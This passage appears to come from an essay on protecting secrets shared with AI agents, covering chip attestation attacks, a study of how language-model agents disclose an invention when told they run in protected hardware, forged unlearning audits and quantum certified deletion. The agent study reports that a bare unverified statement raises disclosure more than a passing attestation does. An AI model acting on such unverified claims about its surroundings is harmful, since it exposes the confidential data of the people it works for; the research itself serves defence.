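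The chipmakers never promised to stop such attacks. According to *AMD SEV-SNP*, AMD's design assumes that the company housing the machine may try to spy on it through software but won't tamper with the chips. That may be reasonable for a large cloud provider with a reputation to lose, but it is a poor assumption if the manufacturer owns the machine that is supposed to forget the engineer's design. The engineer should therefore insist on hardware that neither side can physically access.

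Keeping the manufacturer away from the machine would not have been enough to protect the engineer's design on one generation of AMD's server chips. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts the root secret from which the chip derives its signing keys. Anyone with that secret could produce a valid signature for firmware that the machine isn't running. The signature and the hash would both check out, so the engineer would send her design to a machine that keeps it.

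### Whether agents believe the evidence

An agent cannot sense what kind of machine it is running on and depends on what it reads in its context. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026) tested how ten language models respond to evidence about their surroundings. Each model played an inventor's agent answering questions from an investor's agent. Another model scored how much of the invention the inventor's agent revealed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). The test used ten inventions and 2,000 runs.

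| What the seller's agent learned about its surroundings | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| No protected hardware | 0.303 |
| A statement that it was in protected hardware | 0.445 |
| The same statement, and an attestation that passed | 0.468 |
| The same statement, and an attestation that failed | 0.091 |

On average, the bare statement raised disclosure about six times as much as adding a passing attestation did, but the models varied widely. Claude Sonnet 4.6's disclosure rose from 0.24 to 0.64 when the attestation passed, while GPT-4o disclosed much less than it had with the statement alone. All ten models disclosed less when the attestation failed.

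No model ran in protected hardware, and the attestation was only a tool's reply of true or false. The test also treats disclosure as a sign of confidence, although a model may hold back for other reasons. Still, the results suggest that the engineer shouldn't leave the check to her agent. Ordinary software can withhold the design until it has verified the signature, however persuasive the buyer's message is.

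### Why weights cannot prove unlearning

A company that has trained a model on the price list might unlearn it and offer the supplier the new weights as proof. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, showed why this fails. Training takes a small batch of documents, calculates a gradient for each, which is the direction in which that document would push the weights, and applies the average:

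new weights = old weights − η × average gradient,

where η sets the size of the step. Take a model with a single weight. If the two documents in a batch have gradients of 2 and 6, the average is 4. Another batch with gradients of 3 and 5 has the same average, so the new weight doesn't reveal which batch the company used. The same weights may therefore be reachable with or without the price list.

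Besides the weights, the supplier could ask for a log of every batch and every intermediate set of weights, so that an auditor can recalculate each step. But the company can replace each batch in the log that contained the price list with a different batch that has nearly the same average gradient. The auditor's calculations will still match the log to within a small tolerance, although the company never retrained anything. Thudi and colleagues conclude that an auditor can verify only the procedure the company carried out, not its result.

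Convincing forgeries have turned out to be difficult to make. Honest recalculations also differ slightly, because computers round numbers and may add them in a different order. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured these differences in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* and found that known forging methods left errors often several orders of magnitude larger. An auditor who sets a strict tolerance would catch such forgeries.

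Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, reached a similar conclusion by mathematics. If an auditor tolerates an error of ε, the volume of data that could pass as a substitute shrinks roughly in line with

ε^((*d* − *r*)/2),

where *d* is the number of values that describe a data point and *r* is a smaller number that depends on the model. If *d* − *r* is 20, a tolerance ten times as strict makes this figure ten billion times smaller. A forger can search for suitable data instead of waiting to come across it, but Dixit and colleagues expect such data to look unusual enough for statistical tests to detect. *zkUnlearner* (2025) takes another route, with zero-knowledge proofs that the company carried out the unlearning procedure, and adds defences against two known kinds of forgery.

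These checks need the training log or a proof built during training, so the weights alone still can't prove that a model has forgotten. The supplier can sometimes refute a false claim of forgetting, for instance if the model recites the prices or a relearning test brings them back. But even a flawless proof covers only the new model, so the company could retrain honestly, pass the audit and keep the old weights on another disk.

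### Quantum certified deletion

Quantum physics offers a kind of information that nobody can copy. The no-cloning theorem of 1982 states that no machine can duplicate an unknown quantum state. Suppose a machine could copy the two basic states, turning |0⟩ into |0⟩|0⟩ and |1⟩ into |1⟩|1⟩. Quantum mechanics is linear, so if the machine receives the mixture (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2, it must produce

(|0⟩|0⟩ + |1⟩|1⟩)/√2.

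Two genuine copies would be

(|0⟩|0⟩ + |0⟩|1⟩ + |1⟩|0⟩ + |1⟩|1⟩)/2,

which is a different state. The machine therefore fails on the mixture.

Quantum states alone are not enough to make a one-time program, as Broadbent, Gutoski and Stebila proved in a 2013 paper. A user could run the program, read the answer while barely disturbing the state, reverse the computation and try another input. The program still needs special hardware that stores two values, releases one and destroys the other. Schlegel and Sun cite the 2013 paper but write that quantum mechanics could achieve one-time programs in theory.

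Certified deletion is possible, however. In a scheme that Broadbent and Islam published in 2020, the supplier sends its encrypted price list as a string of photons. It prepares some "upright" and others "diagonally", and keeps secret which is which. Upright photons carry the message and diagonal ones serve as checks. Measuring a photon the wrong way gives a random result and destroys what it carried. To delete the message, the company measures every photon diagonally and returns the results, which the supplier compares with its record of the check photons. If the company had instead measured everything upright, hoping to decrypt the message later, it would get each check right only half the time and would pass 40 checks about once in a trillion attempts. After an honest deletion, the company can't read the message even if it later obtains the key.

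The certificate is convincing only because the company didn't have the key when it deleted the message. An agent that has to work with the prices needs the key, which reveals how to measure each photon. It can then read the whole list without disturbing the photons, save the prices as ordinary text, and still return a perfect certificate.
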